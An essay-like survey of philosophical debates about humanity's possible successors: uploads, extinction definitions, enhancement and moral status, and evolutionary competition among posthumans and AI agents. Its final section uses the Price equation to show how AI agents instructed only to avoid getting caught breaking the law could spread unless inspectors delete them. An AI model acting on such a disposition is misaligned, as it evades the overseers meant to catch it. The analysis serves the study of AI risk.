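Other philosophers also disagree. A 2009 survey asked 931 of them about a teletransporter that destroys a traveller and builds an exact duplicate from new matter. Chalmers reports that 38% accepted or leaned towards calling this survival and 31% death. Opinions about such cases depend heavily on what people take a person to be. Supporters of a psychological view favoured survival by 67% to 22%, while supporters of a biological view favoured death by 70% to 12%.

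### Who counts as "us"

Humanity has always survived as new people replace old ones, so a theory of personal survival is not enough to determine when humanity survives. Writers who warn that AI could destroy humanity rarely say who "we" are, and Sauchelli argues that they need a definition broad enough to include some of our descendants but narrow enough to exclude dangerous AI.

Membership of *Homo sapiens* is too narrow. Suppose that environmental damage changes our descendants until biologists rightly classify them as a new species. They still speak some of our languages, enjoy our books and have minds much like ours. Few people would say that we had gone extinct. Sauchelli therefore considers a wider property, H, which a being has if it is either a member of *Homo sapiens* or another biological organism properly related to the species. The relation might combine ancestry with the ability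 to appreciate and develop our culture. (Roden's concept of descent, by contrast, does not require biology.)

Definition H excludes any AI that is not a biological organism, which is what people who worry about AI want, but it also excludes uploads. A transhumanist who expects to live on in a computer would have to describe the complete success of her plan as human extinction. Sauchelli argues that she must give up either the definition or the belief that she could survive without a biological body.

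Animalists can build H into their theory by saying that to be one of us is to be a living organism of some properly related species. Sauchelli doubts that such an open-ended, either-or property could be anyone's basic nature. He also imagines the environment deteriorating so badly that people have to replace everything except their brains or nervous systems with artificial parts, perhaps intending to return to biological bodies later. These animalists would have to say that the operations made us extinct, even if every patient recovered and went back to work.

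A supporter of the psychological view can drop H and admit these patients, along with uploads if functionalism is right. But she then has trouble excluding dangerous AI. A machine could have memories, plans, a stable character and conscious experience, and still decide to kill everyone. Its intentions would not disqualify it, because cruel people are still human. She could require a biological nervous system, arguing that consciousness needs one, but this would exclude uploads again and still admit a murderous superintelligence grown from living tissue.

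So neither theory sets the boundary of humanity where Sauchelli's opponents want it. How dangerous an AI is depends mostly on its goals and abilities, and on either theory these don't determine whether it is one of us. It would be better to define humanity first and then ask separately which beings threaten it, accepting that some of them may be members.

Sauchelli does not choose between the theories. He doubts that present AI systems count as some of us, because he is not convinced that the laws of nature allow our kind of consciousness in digital form. He adds that these systems might still deserve moral consideration, as some animals do.

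### A world of uploads and unrelated AIs

Suppose that the last human organism dies peacefully in 2400. A million uploads remain, made by destructively copying the brains of people who wanted more time. A million AIs that engineers designed from scratch also remain. Assume for now that both groups are intelligent and conscious.

For an animalist, none of them is one of us. The uploads remember the childhoods of other beings, all of whom are dead. Replacing *Homo sapiens* with H makes no difference, because uploads are not organisms. If the AIs then raised babies from frozen embryos, humans would exist again, but the uploads still would not be among them.

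If functionalism is true, the psychological view separates the two groups, because each upload is psychologically continuous with someone who once had a body. If Chalmers's optimism about uploading is correct, a million people are still alive. If the duplication objection succeeds, the uploads are new people created after the scan, though on Parfit's view the originals may have kept what matters in survival.

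No one doubts that a baby born tomorrow will carry humanity on, even though nobody who ever lived survives as that baby, and nobody survives as one of the AIs either. If the baby is one of us because she has, or will have, a certain kind of mind, then an AI with that kind of mind is one of us too. By that standard, so are intelligent aliens who have no connection with us. Excluding them would require adding some relation to humanity, such as ancestry or a shared culture, which AIs that people built and taught might well have.

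If consciousness requires living tissue, neither group would be conscious, and most supporters of the psychological view would agree with the animalists that we were gone.

### Definitions of extinction and existential risk

Much of the literature on existential risk avoids the question of what we are by considering intelligent life more broadly. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in *Existential Risks* (2002) for threats that could cause "our extinction" or destroy the potential of Earth-originating intelligent life. These two standards give different results in 2400, when our species is gone but intelligent life remains. IEET's *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk* finds the same division in the wider literature, where some definitions concern our species and others concern intelligent life.

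In 2013, Bostrom defined existential risks as those that threaten the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life or the permanent, drastic destruction of its potential for desirable development. He wrote that there is no reason to suppose that the biological concept of a species matches what we have reason to value. Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, but adds that "humanity" should include any new kinds of moral agents we give rise to.

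Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, adds a requirement of sentience. She argues that the best extinction-based definition of existential catastrophe is roughly the premature end of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life. The definition includes "premature" because the universe will eventually become uninhabitable anyway, and "Earth-originating" because the survival of distant aliens would not make up for our loss. Replacement by AI need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view if the AI has the intelligence and sentience that made humans special.

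Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, rejects this approach. She defines humanity as human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing, so on her view humanity ends if uploads or AIs replace it, even if they can do everything humans can. She grants that the difference might not matter from the point of view of the universe, but thinks kinship with our own kind may matter to us. Sauchelli objects that she needs to explain why this kinship should guide rational choices. The objection is fair if she wants to persuade a transhumanist, but people rarely need such an explanation to care about their relatives.

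The definitions give the following results if humans are gone and only one kind of successor remains.

| What "humanity" means | Conscious uploads remain | Conscious, unrelated AIs remain | Unconscious AIs remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Homo sapiens* | Extinct | Extinct | Extinct |
| Human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing | Extinct | Extinct | Extinct |
| Earth-originating intelligent life | Survives | Survives | Survives, if they count as life |
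| Humans and any new moral agents they give rise to | Survives, if the uploads are moral agents | Survives, if the AIs are moral agents | Survives only if moral agency does not require consciousness |
| Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life | Survives | Survives | Extinct |

Survival in this sense does not make an outcome good, and whether extinction with successors would be bad is a further question. A global dictatorship that keeps everyone miserable for ever is not extinction, but Greaves wants the term "existential catastrophe" to cover it. Her preferred definition is therefore about value. Let *V* be the expected value of the future as things stand, *V*(C) its expected value if event C happens, and *V*(X) its expected value if humanity, in her broad sense, went extinct at once and without pain. Then C is an existential catastrophe if it brings about a permanent loss such that

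*V* − *V*(C) > α × (*V* − *V*(X)),

where α is a large fraction. She suggests that 90% or 50% would be reasonable.

For example, suppose that *V* is 100, *V*(X) is 0, and AIs replace us. Suppose also that there is a 30% chance that they are conscious and their future is worth as much as ours would have been, and a 70% chance that they feel nothing and their future is worth nothing. *V*(C) is then 30, and the expected loss is 70, so replacement is an existential catastrophe if α is 50% but not if it is 90%. Greaves notes that even unconscious successors might not be a catastrophe if they created large numbers of other beings with good lives.

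Greaves's definition uses the probabilities that the evidence supports, so what counts as an existential catastrophe depends on what evidence the person judging has at the time. Suppose that the last humans have excellent but misleading evidence that their successors are conscious. On that evidence, replacement is not an existential catastrophe, even if nobody ever feels anything again. Greaves also considers defining a catastrophe by the value actually lost. Replacement would then be a catastrophe, though the humans couldn't know this beforehand and nobody conscious would be left to discover it.

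## Enhanced descendants and higher moral status, 1997 to 2013

Humanity could also acquire successors through ordinary parenthood, and these, unlike uploads, would still be biological. Genetic enhancement means deliberately altering genes to give people greater capacities than they would otherwise have. If the changes are inheritable, each generation can add to them. From the late 1990s, biologists, lawyers and philosophers argued over whether this would divide humanity into separate species, and whether enhanced people would have higher moral status than everyone else.

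### How a species could divide

In *Remaking Eden* (1997), Lee Silver, a molecular biologist at Princeton, imagined the United States in 2350. A tenth of the population are "GenRich", descended from people who added synthetic genes to their embryos. The rest are "Naturals", who do low-paid work and can't afford the genes. Parents had bought their children resistance to disease or a talent for music without intending to create a new species, and those children grew up and bought more for their own. GenRich parents then discourage marriages that would dilute their expensive genes, the two classes mix less with each generation, and eventually they can no longer have children together.

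Silver's two classes would then be separate species under the standard biological species concept, which defines a species as a group of populations that can interbreed and are reproductively isolated from other groups. Barriers to reproduction can act before conception, as when two populations live apart or do not find each other attractive, or afterwards, as when a horse and a donkey produce a mule, which is nearly always sterile. Silver's classes might develop both kinds. Class prejudice would keep most couples apart, and if the GenRich carried their purchased genes on an extra pair of chromosomes, a child with one GenRich parent would inherit an unpaired chromosome and might have trouble having children.

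The philosopher Nicholas Agar used this concept in *Humanity's End* (2010) to argue that radical enhancement, which takes people far beyond the normal human range, would probably also take them out of the human species. He thinks some experiences and ways of living are valuable for members of one species but not for members of another, so a person who left the species might lose much of what had made her life worth living.

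The philosopher Allen Buchanan replies that the gene transfer technology that creates reproductive barriers also weakens them. A laboratory that can insert a gene into an embryo can use one from someone with whom the parents could never have conceived. A GenRich man and a Natural woman whose chromosomes no longer match might still have a healthy child with a technician's help, if they want to and can pay.

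The concept also applies to populations, so it gives odd results for individuals. A man who cannot have children with anyone still belongs to the human species, and a woman whose enhancements made her infertile with every human male would not have founded a new one. Only a population's history over many generations could show that it had split off. Genetic branching is possible, but it would require people to keep the two groups apart for a very long time even though they could reunite them. David Roden later rejected species membership as a test of who is posthuman.

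### The case for a ban

In 2002, the legal scholars George Annas, Lori Andrews and Rosario Isasi called for an international treaty against human cloning and inheritable genetic alterations, and wanted both classed as crimes against humanity. In a passage that Bostrom quotes in *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (2005), they predict that a posthuman species would probably see ordinary humans as savages, fit for slavery or slaughter. Ordinary humans might foresee this and strike first. Because either side could start a genocide, the scholars conclude that species-altering experiments are potential weapons of mass destruction.

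The danger they describe does not require a separate species. Slaveholders had children with the people they enslaved, so the ability to interbreed did not prevent slavery. Slavery was possible because one group had far more power than another and did not recognise its members as equals. Enhancement could create those conditions long before it produced a second species, and a ban on species-altering changes might not prevent them.

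In *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), the political theorist Francis Fukuyama argues that equal rights depend on a shared human nature, the traits typical of our species because of its genes. He believes that beneath their accidental characteristics, all humans share an essential quality, which he calls Factor X, that entitles them to a higher moral status than the rest of nature. He identifies it with the whole that reason, language and emotion form together, not with any one of them. He fears that if engineers alter that whole in some people, we will lose the basis for treating everyone as equals.

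Because Fukuyama doesn't equate Factor X with any single trait, a person who lacks language or has a poor memory does not obviously lack it. But this also makes his argument hard to apply. Without knowing what Factor X is, nobody can say whether doubling the human lifespan would destroy it or whether it would survive much greater changes.

### Posthuman dignity

Bostrom distinguishes the fear that becoming posthuman would degrade us from the fear that posthumans would harm those who stayed human. The bioethicist Leon Kass, who holds the first fear, warns that the technical conquest of human nature would make people resemble the contented inhabitants of Huxley's *Brave New World*. Bostrom answers that those characters are not enhanced and that their rulers have deliberately stunted most of them, which is the opposite of what he proposes.

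As for violence, Bostrom argues that laws and institutions already protect weak people from strong ones. The tallest 90% of the population could in principle band together and enslave the shortest 10%, but they don't. He also expects a continuum of differently modified people that overlaps with the unmodified, rather than two camps.

Bostrom's comparison with height works only if he is right that enhanced and unenhanced people would form a continuum. Tall people can have short parents and children, and have no common interest as a group, whereas Silver's GenRich live apart, marry each other and share an interest in cheap labour. A review of Buchanan's book *Beyond Humanity* raises the further problem that enhancement would also take place outside reasonably liberal and democratic societies, where institutions may not protect anyone. Bostrom makes an exception for any being powerful enough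 to take over the planet, alone or with a few others, and says its creators would be obliged to ensure that it was humane.

In his reply to Fukuyama, Bostrom distinguishes dignity as moral status, in particular an inalienable right to a basic level of respect, from dignity as excellence or worthiness, which people have in very different amounts. Posthumans could have both. Bostrom accuses Fukuyama of assuming that recognition is a fixed quantity, so that giving it to new beings must take it from someone else. Western societies have extended full status to women, to men without property and to non-white people, and the total amount of recognition has grown.

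But those people already had every capacity on which the others based their claim to respect. Including them corrected a mistake and gave no one a reason to rank the existing members lower. Beings with capacities far greater than any human's might give such a reason, so these precedents do not settle the matter.

Bostrom (2008), in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, defines a posthuman as a being with at least one general central capacity that greatly exceeds the maximum any current human could attain without new technology. He lists three such capacities: healthspan, which is the capacity to stay healthy and active; cognition; and emotion, which includes the capacity to enjoy life. An otherwise ordinary woman who was still fit at 170 would therefore be posthuman.

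This definition differs from the biological one. The woman of 170 might have human grandchildren and belong to our species, while a population could become reproductively isolated without being better than us at anything. Bostrom's definition also does not settle the moral status of posthumans. He assumes for his argument that human and posthuman persons have the same status, and claims only that some posthuman lives would be very good for those who lived them. He points out that a person with a long and joyful life does not have higher moral status than a person with a short and wretched one, even though the first life is better.

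### Personhood as a threshold

Buchanan's *Moral Status and Human Enhancement* (2009) examines whether enhancement could give someone a higher moral status. Buchanan treats moral status as comparative, so two beings may both have it while one has more. For example, most people think a person has a higher status than a sheep.

On a scalar view, moral status rises continuously with some capacity. On a threshold view, a being gains a status by having enough of the capacity, and having more doesn't raise that status, just as a citizen gets one vote at eighteen and no more with age. Buchanan holds a threshold view of persons, by whom he means beings that can act on reasons and hold one another accountable. On his view, everyone with this capacity has the same status, however well or badly they use it.

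Buchanan points out that some people now reason far better than others, yet nobody thinks a brilliant judge has a stronger right to life than a foolish defendant. More of the same ability would presumably produce an enhanced person, not a being with higher moral status. He grants that our failure to imagine a higher status does not prove it impossible, but he finds the claim unconvincing until someone describes what would confer that status.

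Agar (2012), in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, answers with a distinction credited to Thomas Douglas. Beyond a strong threshold, no improvement raises status. Beyond a weak threshold, moderate improvements make no difference, but very large ones might. By analogy, an American can vote at eighteen but is not eligible to be president until thirty-five. If everyone we had ever met was between eighteen and thirty-four, we might conclude that age stops mattering at eighteen. We should expect existing humans to have equal status under either kind of threshold, so their equality is not evidence for the strong kind.

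### Room above persons

Another reason to doubt that any being could rank above persons is that persons are supposed to be inviolable. If nobody may sacrifice them for the benefit of others, it is hard to see how any being could have a higher status. McMahan (2009), in *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement*, replies that hardly anyone believes persons are literally inviolable. Most people accept that it is permissible to kill one innocent person if nothing else would save a very large number of others from murder. Inviolability therefore comes in degrees, and a being could have more of it than we do.

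McMahan imagines "supra-persons", whose psychological capacities exceed ours by more than ours exceed those of the highest animals. If killing one innocent person is permissible when it is the only way to save about a thousand others from being murdered, McMahan thinks it plausible that saving 950 supra-persons, or 900, could justify the same killing. Killing one supra-person might be justified only if it saved 1,100 ordinary people, or even 2,000.

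These figures don't isolate the effect of moral status, because McMahan also supposes that supra-persons live longer and are capable of greater well-being, so each would lose more by dying. If 900 supra-persons stood to lose as much as a thousand of us, that could explain the lower number even if everyone had equal moral status.

McMahan suspects that Buchanan is right about increases in our present capacities, but thinks that enhancement might produce new ones, as evolution produced self-consciousness by improving on what animals already had. His best example is free will, in the strong sense of a power to make choices that earlier causes do not determine. Many people have thought that this power raises us above animals. If they are right about its importance, but we lack it and supra-persons have it, then supra-persons would rank above us by the same standard. Many philosophers consider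 this kind of free will incoherent, and McMahan admits that his speculations prove nothing. But he finds it "too congenial to be true" that the only important line in moral status should fall just below us.

Agar tries to explain why we cannot describe the status of post-persons, his term for beings with a moral status above that of persons. If that status comes from a mental capacity, anyone who fully understood the capacity could exercise it, at least haltingly, and would already have the status. For example, someone who really understands Gödel's incompleteness theorem can work through the main steps of the proof. So our failure to describe post-persons does not show that they are impossible.

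Agar's positive argument is inductive. Rocks have a moral status of zero, sheep and toads have some, and persons have more. Practical reasoning, unlike knowledge of English, has no upper limit. Since the small range of minds we know contains three levels of moral status, Agar thinks it unlikely that the limitless range above us contains no more. He adds that we should defer to cognitively superior beings who sincerely tell us that higher levels exist, as he defers to mathematicians who tell him that 0.999 recurring equals 1.

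Agar's induction is weaker than he suggests. A status of zero is hard to distinguish from no status, which leaves two levels rather than three. The levels may also come from differences in kind, since sheep can suffer and persons can be held responsible for what they do, and there may be no third such difference above persons. The mathematicians can show their proof to any patient student and gain nothing if the student accepts it, whereas post-persons would be asking us to accept their privileges on grounds we could not follow. Agar requires post-persons to be sincere, but aristocrats have also sincerely believed they were superior.

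Some philosophers reject levels of moral status. Douglas (2012), in *Self-serving bias and the structure of moral status*, describes the Interests Model, which David DeGrazia tentatively defends. On this model, all sentient beings have the same status, but those with more or stronger interests can be owed more, which is why it is normally right to save a human rather than a dog. Enhancement could therefore give someone greater moral claims without raising their status.

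According to *Weak transhumanism*, J. Gray argued in 2020 that radical enhancement could lower moral status rather than raise it. On Buchanan's account, this would happen if someone "improved" herself in a way that left her unable to answer for her actions.

### One place in the boat

Suppose a ferry has sunk, and a woman in a rowing boat can save only one of two swimmers, Carla or Edwin. Carla is an ordinary person, while Edwin's enhancements let him reason and plan far better than any human ever has. If saved, either would live another forty equally good years, and nobody depends on either of them.

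If personhood is a strong threshold, Carla and Edwin have the same moral status. The rower then has no reason to choose Edwin for his superior reasoning, and she might fairly toss a coin.

If status is scalar, Edwin's counts for more. Let Carla's status be 1 and Edwin's 1.5. One simple way to apply the view is to multiply each person's status by the years he or she would lose:

Carla: 1 × 40 = 40

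Edwin: 1.5 × 40 = 60

The rower should then save Edwin. But if he had only twenty years left, his total would be 30 and she should save Carla, so the one with higher status does not always take priority.

If there is a second threshold, as McMahan and Agar think possible, and Edwin has crossed it, he has the stronger claim. If he is only somewhat better at reasoning than the best humans, he is still Carla's equal, and the rower can toss a coin to decide between them.

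Now suppose that Edwin would live for another 160 years. Someone who believes in a strong threshold might then save him because he has more to lose, just as she would save a woman of twenty before a woman of ninety, even though his moral status is no higher. The case has to begin with equal losses because real enhancements would probably lengthen lives as well as sharpen minds, and people could easily mistake a larger loss for a higher status.

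The boat case also differs from McMahan's cases, because leaving Carla in the water is not the same as killing her to save Edwin. Someone could think that the rower should toss a coin and still hold that killing Edwin would need more justification than killing Carla.

A strong threshold is the safest view for ordinary humans, because it gives them equal status with whatever comes after them. A second threshold leaves them equal to each other but below post-persons. The scalar view is worse for most of them because it also ranks existing people. On this view, if Carla's sister reasons slightly better than Carla does, the sister should get the place in the boat. McMahan says he knows of nobody who believes that a person's protection from sacrifice varies in this way.

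### Humans with cognitive disabilities

Most people with cognitive disabilities can act on reasons and be held accountable for their actions, so on Buchanan's account they are persons with the same moral status as anyone else. The scalar view would give many of them a lower status than other people. This implication is a strong reason to reject the view, though a critic could say that it shows only how much we dislike the conclusion.

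However, a threshold does not protect everyone. McMahan discusses conscious humans whose mental capacities and inborn potential are no higher than those of the most developed animals. If the ability to reason practically gives persons their special status, these humans do not have that status. A second threshold for post-persons would not change their position, because they are already below the first.

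Most people refuse to accept this. They would not kill such a human for his organs, though many would kill a chimpanzee with equal or greater abilities to save a human life. McMahan argues that nobody has shown how to reconcile these beliefs. Supra-persons make the problem harder. If supra-persons have the same status as us, and we have the same status as the most severely disabled humans, then supra-persons rank no higher than those humans, even though the mental gap between them is more than twice the gap between us and the higher animals. If such a large difference does not affect status, it is hard to see why a smaller one should put chimpanzees below us.

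If moral status depended on belonging to the human species, every disabled human's status would be secure, as Fukuyama wants. But McMahan points out that most people think some uses of human embryos are permissible, so they do not treat species membership as sufficient. He also finds it odd that we might need a biologist to tell us someone's moral status. If the biological species concept decided moral status, the rights of Silver's GenRich could depend on whether they could still have children with Naturals.

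The Interests Model protects severely disabled humans without appealing to their species. It also requires people to give the comparable interests of animals the same weight, which would rule out much of what people now do to animals. McMahan argues differently but reaches a similar practical conclusion, that anyone who campaigns for the rights of these humans should, for consistency, accept the inconvenience of being a vegetarian.

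### Whether to create post-persons

Agar thinks that post-persons are possible and that it would be wrong to create them. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that they would treat ordinary humans exactly as ordinary humans deserve, and this treatment worries him even though he does not expect post-persons to be cruel.

In what Agar calls a supreme emergency, it may be permissible to sacrifice a few to save very many from serious harm. A supreme opportunity is a chance to gain a great benefit by a sacrifice. We do not let doctors kill one person in an experiment to help others, even if the benefit would be great, but we do let them experiment on monkeys for our benefit. Agar infers that persons are protected by having the highest status of anyone involved, and not simply by being able to reason. Once post-persons existed, we would no longer have the highest status. They might then be entitled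 to use us in medical research, and our close relation to them would make us especially suitable for it. They would probably also think of uses for us that we cannot imagine.

The inference from how we treat animals to how post-persons may treat us assumes that we are entitled to treat animals as we do. McMahan calls the pleasure that meat adds to a meal trivial, and if much of our treatment of animals is wrong, it can't show what post-persons would be entitled to do to us. McMahan's own figures also suggest a much smaller loss, since a being that exceeds us by more than we exceed animals might be only slightly harder to justify sacrificing than we are. Agar replies that the known differences in moral status greatly affect what treatment is permissible, and he expects the next difference to do the same.

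He also doubts that post-persons would compensate us. Monkeys suffer in research on Parkinson's disease, yet no hospital would treat a monkey for the disease before every human patient had been cared for. Since nobody has a duty to create post-persons, we can avoid all these harms by not creating them.

Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, is sympathetic to Agar's claim that post-persons are possible but disputes the claim that creating them would be wrong. In 2013 he argued that Buchanan's answers to the worry fail, while granting that ordinary humans might become less immune to permissible harm. Less immunity need not mean more harm overall. If post-persons sacrificed one ordinary human in a million each year, but their medicine cut the yearly death rate from disease from one in a hundred to one in a thousand, nearly everyone would be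 safer.

That depends on the post-persons sharing their medicine, which Agar doubts they would do. It also leaves open whether the gain to the many would justify the arrangement to the person sacrificed. If Agar is right about status, that person could not complain that the post-persons had wronged her. She could complain only about the people who created them, who might have died long before she was born.

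## Whether what humans value survives competition, from 1998

People may design their successors to be kind, musical or fond of conversation, but competition among the successors could then remove those traits. Moravec had argued that robot firms would outbid humans for land and energy. Robin Hanson, an economist, and Nick Bostrom asked what the same pressure would do to the successors, including any who started with human values.

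### Colonists at the frontier

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), Hanson models a civilisation that spreads from star to star. He mainly wants to explain why astronomers see no sign of aliens, but he also applies the model to our descendants. Colonists land at an "oasis", such as a star with usable resources, build a colony and launch "seeds" towards other oases. Whoever reaches an oasis first keeps it, because nobody enforces property rights ahead of the frontier.

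The central quantity is *G*, the average number of a colony's seeds that survive the flight to the next oasis. In simplified form,

*G* = *R* / (*C* × *A*),

where *R* is the colony's resources at launch, *C* is the cost of each seed, and *A* is the number of seeds it must launch for one to survive. Waiting longer increases *R* but delays the next generation.

Hanson argues that *G* falls to 1 at the leading edge of a long expansion. If some colonists could keep up with the edge while *G* was 2, they could launch a little earlier, accept a smaller *G*, and pull ahead of everyone else. The same reasoning would then apply to them, until no one at the edge had anything to spare. A colony with a thousand units of resources might launch a thousand seeds and lose 999 of them. If it and its descendants each held back a tenth of their resources for an orchestra, *G* would be 0.9, and after 22 generations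 the colony would have about a tenth as many descendants at the front as one that held back nothing.

Selection would therefore leave frontier colonists who mainly value whatever keeps them at the frontier. Hanson compares them to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. Colonists who fell behind but kept their ancestors' preferences would hurry to catch up rather than stay and build a lasting civilisation.

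This result requires colonists' values to vary, colonies to be free to act on them, and the expansion to last long enough for selection to work. *Space races* points out that Hanson's colonists make short hops and so pass through many generations. Settlers who crossed great distances in one flight would pass through few, so competition would have fewer chances to change their values.

Property rights would also change the result, but Hanson doubted that anyone could enforce them. In a March 1998 mailing-list message, he argued that the resources needed to catch colonists who slip ahead grow roughly exponentially with their lead. Hanson (2008) wrote that our descendants' behaviour in space would depend on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era.

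### Bostrom's two routes to loss

Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) extends the worry to intelligent life in general. He rejects the assumption that evolution tends towards more valuable forms of life, and describes two ways it could produce ever more intelligent systems while eliminating everything we care about.

In one scenario, conscious beings survive but work all the time. Humans put much of their effort into jokes, dancing, love and philosophy. Some of these activities may have evolved as displays, because only a healthy and clever person can spare the effort to become good at them. If employers and partners could inspect a mind directly, such displays would lose their purpose, and beings that skipped them would have more resources for growth.

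In the other scenario, minds break up into parts. Suppose an uploaded accountant rents a module that does arithmetic better than she can, then one that negotiates better, then one that chooses her clients. Each rental raises her income, and rivals who refuse to rent lose business. Eventually her firm consists of specialised modules that trade with one another, none of which contains a whole person. Bostrom suggests that such modules might have no experience at all, as seems true of some parts of the human brain. If so, the economy could grow more complex and productive without any conscious being to benefit from it.

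Chalmers's argument about gradual replacement does not apply here, because each of his robots does exactly what a neuron did and so preserves the patient's functional organisation, whereas the accountant buys modules because they work differently. But Bostrom has not shown that efficient modules would lack experience. If consciousness helps a mind to combine information or plan, competition might preserve it.

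*Technology will destroy human nature* (2012) uses Spiegelman's monster to illustrate how competition could eliminate human traits. The biologist Sol Spiegelman repeatedly copied a strand of viral RNA in a test tube. The solution supplied everything the RNA needed for copying, so strands that lost the genes they no longer needed copied faster and took over. In the same way, technology could make human traits unnecessary, and people who gave them up might outcompete those who kept them. However, the RNA had an experimenter to supply its needs, and people, unlike RNA, might be able to foresee what they were losing and agree to stop.

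### Ten per cent against nine

Suppose that two lineages start with equal resources. The growers reinvest all of their surplus and grow by 10% each cycle. The singers spend some of theirs on music and grow by 9%. After *n* cycles, the singers' share of the total is

1.09ⁿ / (1.10ⁿ + 1.09ⁿ).

Their share falls to about 29% after 100 cycles and to 1% after about 503. The fall to 1% takes about five centuries if each cycle lasts a year, or less than seventeen months if each lasts a day.

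The result changes with the assumptions:

| Assumption | Singers' share after 100 cycles | After 503 cycles |
|---|---|---|
| Growers 10%, singers 9% | 29% | 1% |
| Music costs much less, so singers grow by 9.9% | 48% | 39% |
| Music costs nothing, so both grow by 10% | 50% | 50% |
| All growth stops after 100 cycles | 29% | 29% |
| A tax holds growers to 9% | 50% | 50% |

If music slows the singers' growth only slightly, the loss is delayed but not prevented. When singers grow at 9.9% per cycle, their share still falls to 1%, but this takes roughly 5,050 cycles. If music doesn't slow their growth, or offsets the slowdown by making them better workers, competition does not remove it.

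Growth cannot continue at a fixed percentage forever. Nothing travels faster than light, so the volume of space a lineage can reach grows at most with the cube of time, which is eventually slower than any exponential. If expansion ends early enough, the singers keep much of their original share. They could also keep their share at 50% by matching the growers and postponing their music until expansion ends, but this works only if their descendants still care about music after thousands of years without any.

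After 503 cycles at 9%, the singers own more than six billion billion times what they started with. Their shrinking share harms them only if the growers can use their greater wealth to outbid them for something scarce, change the law or take their property by force. Secure property rights would let the singers keep their instruments and concert hall however rich the growers became.

The argument holds only if what we value is a competitive disadvantage, growth lasts, and those who fall behind have little protection. Hanson's frontier meets all three conditions, but a planet with functioning courts may protect those who fall behind.

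### A single authority

Bostrom concludes that under some conditions the only remedy is a worldwide policy that changes which traits succeed. He calls an authority capable of this a singleton, a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or a machine. A singleton could preserve the singers' share without banning competition. A tax that took a tenth of the growers' growth would reduce their growth rate to 9%, which would be enough even if the singleton discarded the revenue.

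The policy has to cover everyone, because growers would move to any country that did not tax them. It also has to begin before colonists scatter through space, if Hanson is right about how hard it would be to catch them.

A singleton could be worse than the competition it replaced. An authority strong enough to protect music everywhere could also suppress it everywhere, and nobody could escape to a rival state or learn from one. The growers might capture the authority. Even honest officials would have to decide which activities deserved protection, and if they left something out, there might be no independent society left to preserve it. A permanent list drawn up by the governments of 1300, for example, might have omitted activities that people value today.

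Competition can be restrained without a singleton. States already protect property, forbid some profitable kinds of work and sign treaties with one another. These weaker arrangements might be enough if the growers' advantage is small or if escape is difficult. If that advantage is large and escape is easy, Bostrom's case for a singleton is stronger, but people would also be more tempted to build one in haste.

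### A society of copied workers

In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson works out in detail what might happen if uploads, which he calls ems (short for emulations), competed without such an authority. He assumes that engineers learn to copy human brains before they can design equally capable AI from scratch, and that they cannot edit the copies much.

Copying drives down wages. Suppose that an em costs two dollars an hour to run and an em who is a good lawyer earns five. Someone can make three dollars an hour by copying the lawyer, and the copying continues until each copy earns little more than two. Ordinary humans can't live on that wage. They survive on investments, pensions or charity, and Hanson expects those who own property to do well at first because the economy may double every month or so.

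Most ems are copies of perhaps a few hundred exceptionally productive people. They live in crowded cities of computer hardware, typically run about a thousand times as fast as a human brain, and work for most of their waking lives. Many are "spurs", copies made to work for a few hours and then end or retire to a slower speed. The age might last only a year or two by the calendar, but a fast em would experience it as thousands of years.

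Hanson argues that these lives would still be worth living. Most people in history lived near subsistence, and we don't usually conclude that they would have been better off never existing. Poverty would also be less harsh for ems, because virtual food and sunlight cost almost nothing and no em would need to feel hunger or pain. Hanson expects ems to be reasonably content, since employers would copy people who work well and want to go on working.

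Ems' own testimony is difficult to assess because firms choose whom to copy. If a firm copies only volunteers, all its workers will have volunteered, but it could just as easily select people who endure misery without complaint. Still, ems chosen because they love their work are not necessarily wrong when they say they love it.

Hanson compares a spur's end to forgetting the events of an evening. On Parfit's view, that may be close to the truth, since another copy carries on nearly all of the spur's memories and plans. But a spur that badly wants to continue may take little comfort in the survival of another copy with the same childhood.

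Ems might also not be conscious. Carl Shulman observes that emulations that function enough like us could replace human workers in almost any mental task, whether or not the emulations have mental states. An employer could therefore fill a city with ems without knowing whether they were conscious, and would have no commercial reason to find out.

The scenario's humanlike culture also depends on nobody being able to edit ems much. If engineers learn to remove an em's interest in jokes, or to sell its legal skills separately, the em economy turns into one of Bostrom's scenarios, and Hanson's case for worthwhile lives covers only a short period before that. His order of events has not held so far, since companies already sell AI systems that do paid work, while nobody has emulated a human brain.

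### Selection among AI agents

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety makes the evolutionary argument about AI designed from scratch. He starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some kinds must spread faster than others. AI agents meet all three if firms adapt them to different jobs, build new versions from old ones, and copy whatever succeeds.

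The Price equation, which Hendrycks cites, describes how the average value *z̄* of a trait changes. If copies keep the trait unaltered, it reduces to

Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*) / *w̄*,

where *w* is the number of copies an agent leaves, *w̄* is the average of *w*, and the covariance measures how far the trait goes with leaving more copies. Suppose that half of all business agents have instructions never to break the law, and half have instructions only to avoid getting caught. Give the cautious agents a *z* of 0 and the others a *z* of 1. If the cautious ones leave 1 copy each and the others 1.2, the average is 1.1 and the covariance is 0.05. The share of lawbreaking agents rises from 50% to about 54.5% in one generation.

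But if inspectors catch and delete a fifth of the lawbreakers' copies, each lawbreaker leaves an average of 0.96 copies. The covariance becomes negative, and the lawbreakers' share falls to about 49%. When the three conditions hold, selection will happen, but the rewards and penalties in the environment determine its direction. Dog breeds also vary, inherit traits and spread at different rates, and breeders have used this to make dogs friendly.

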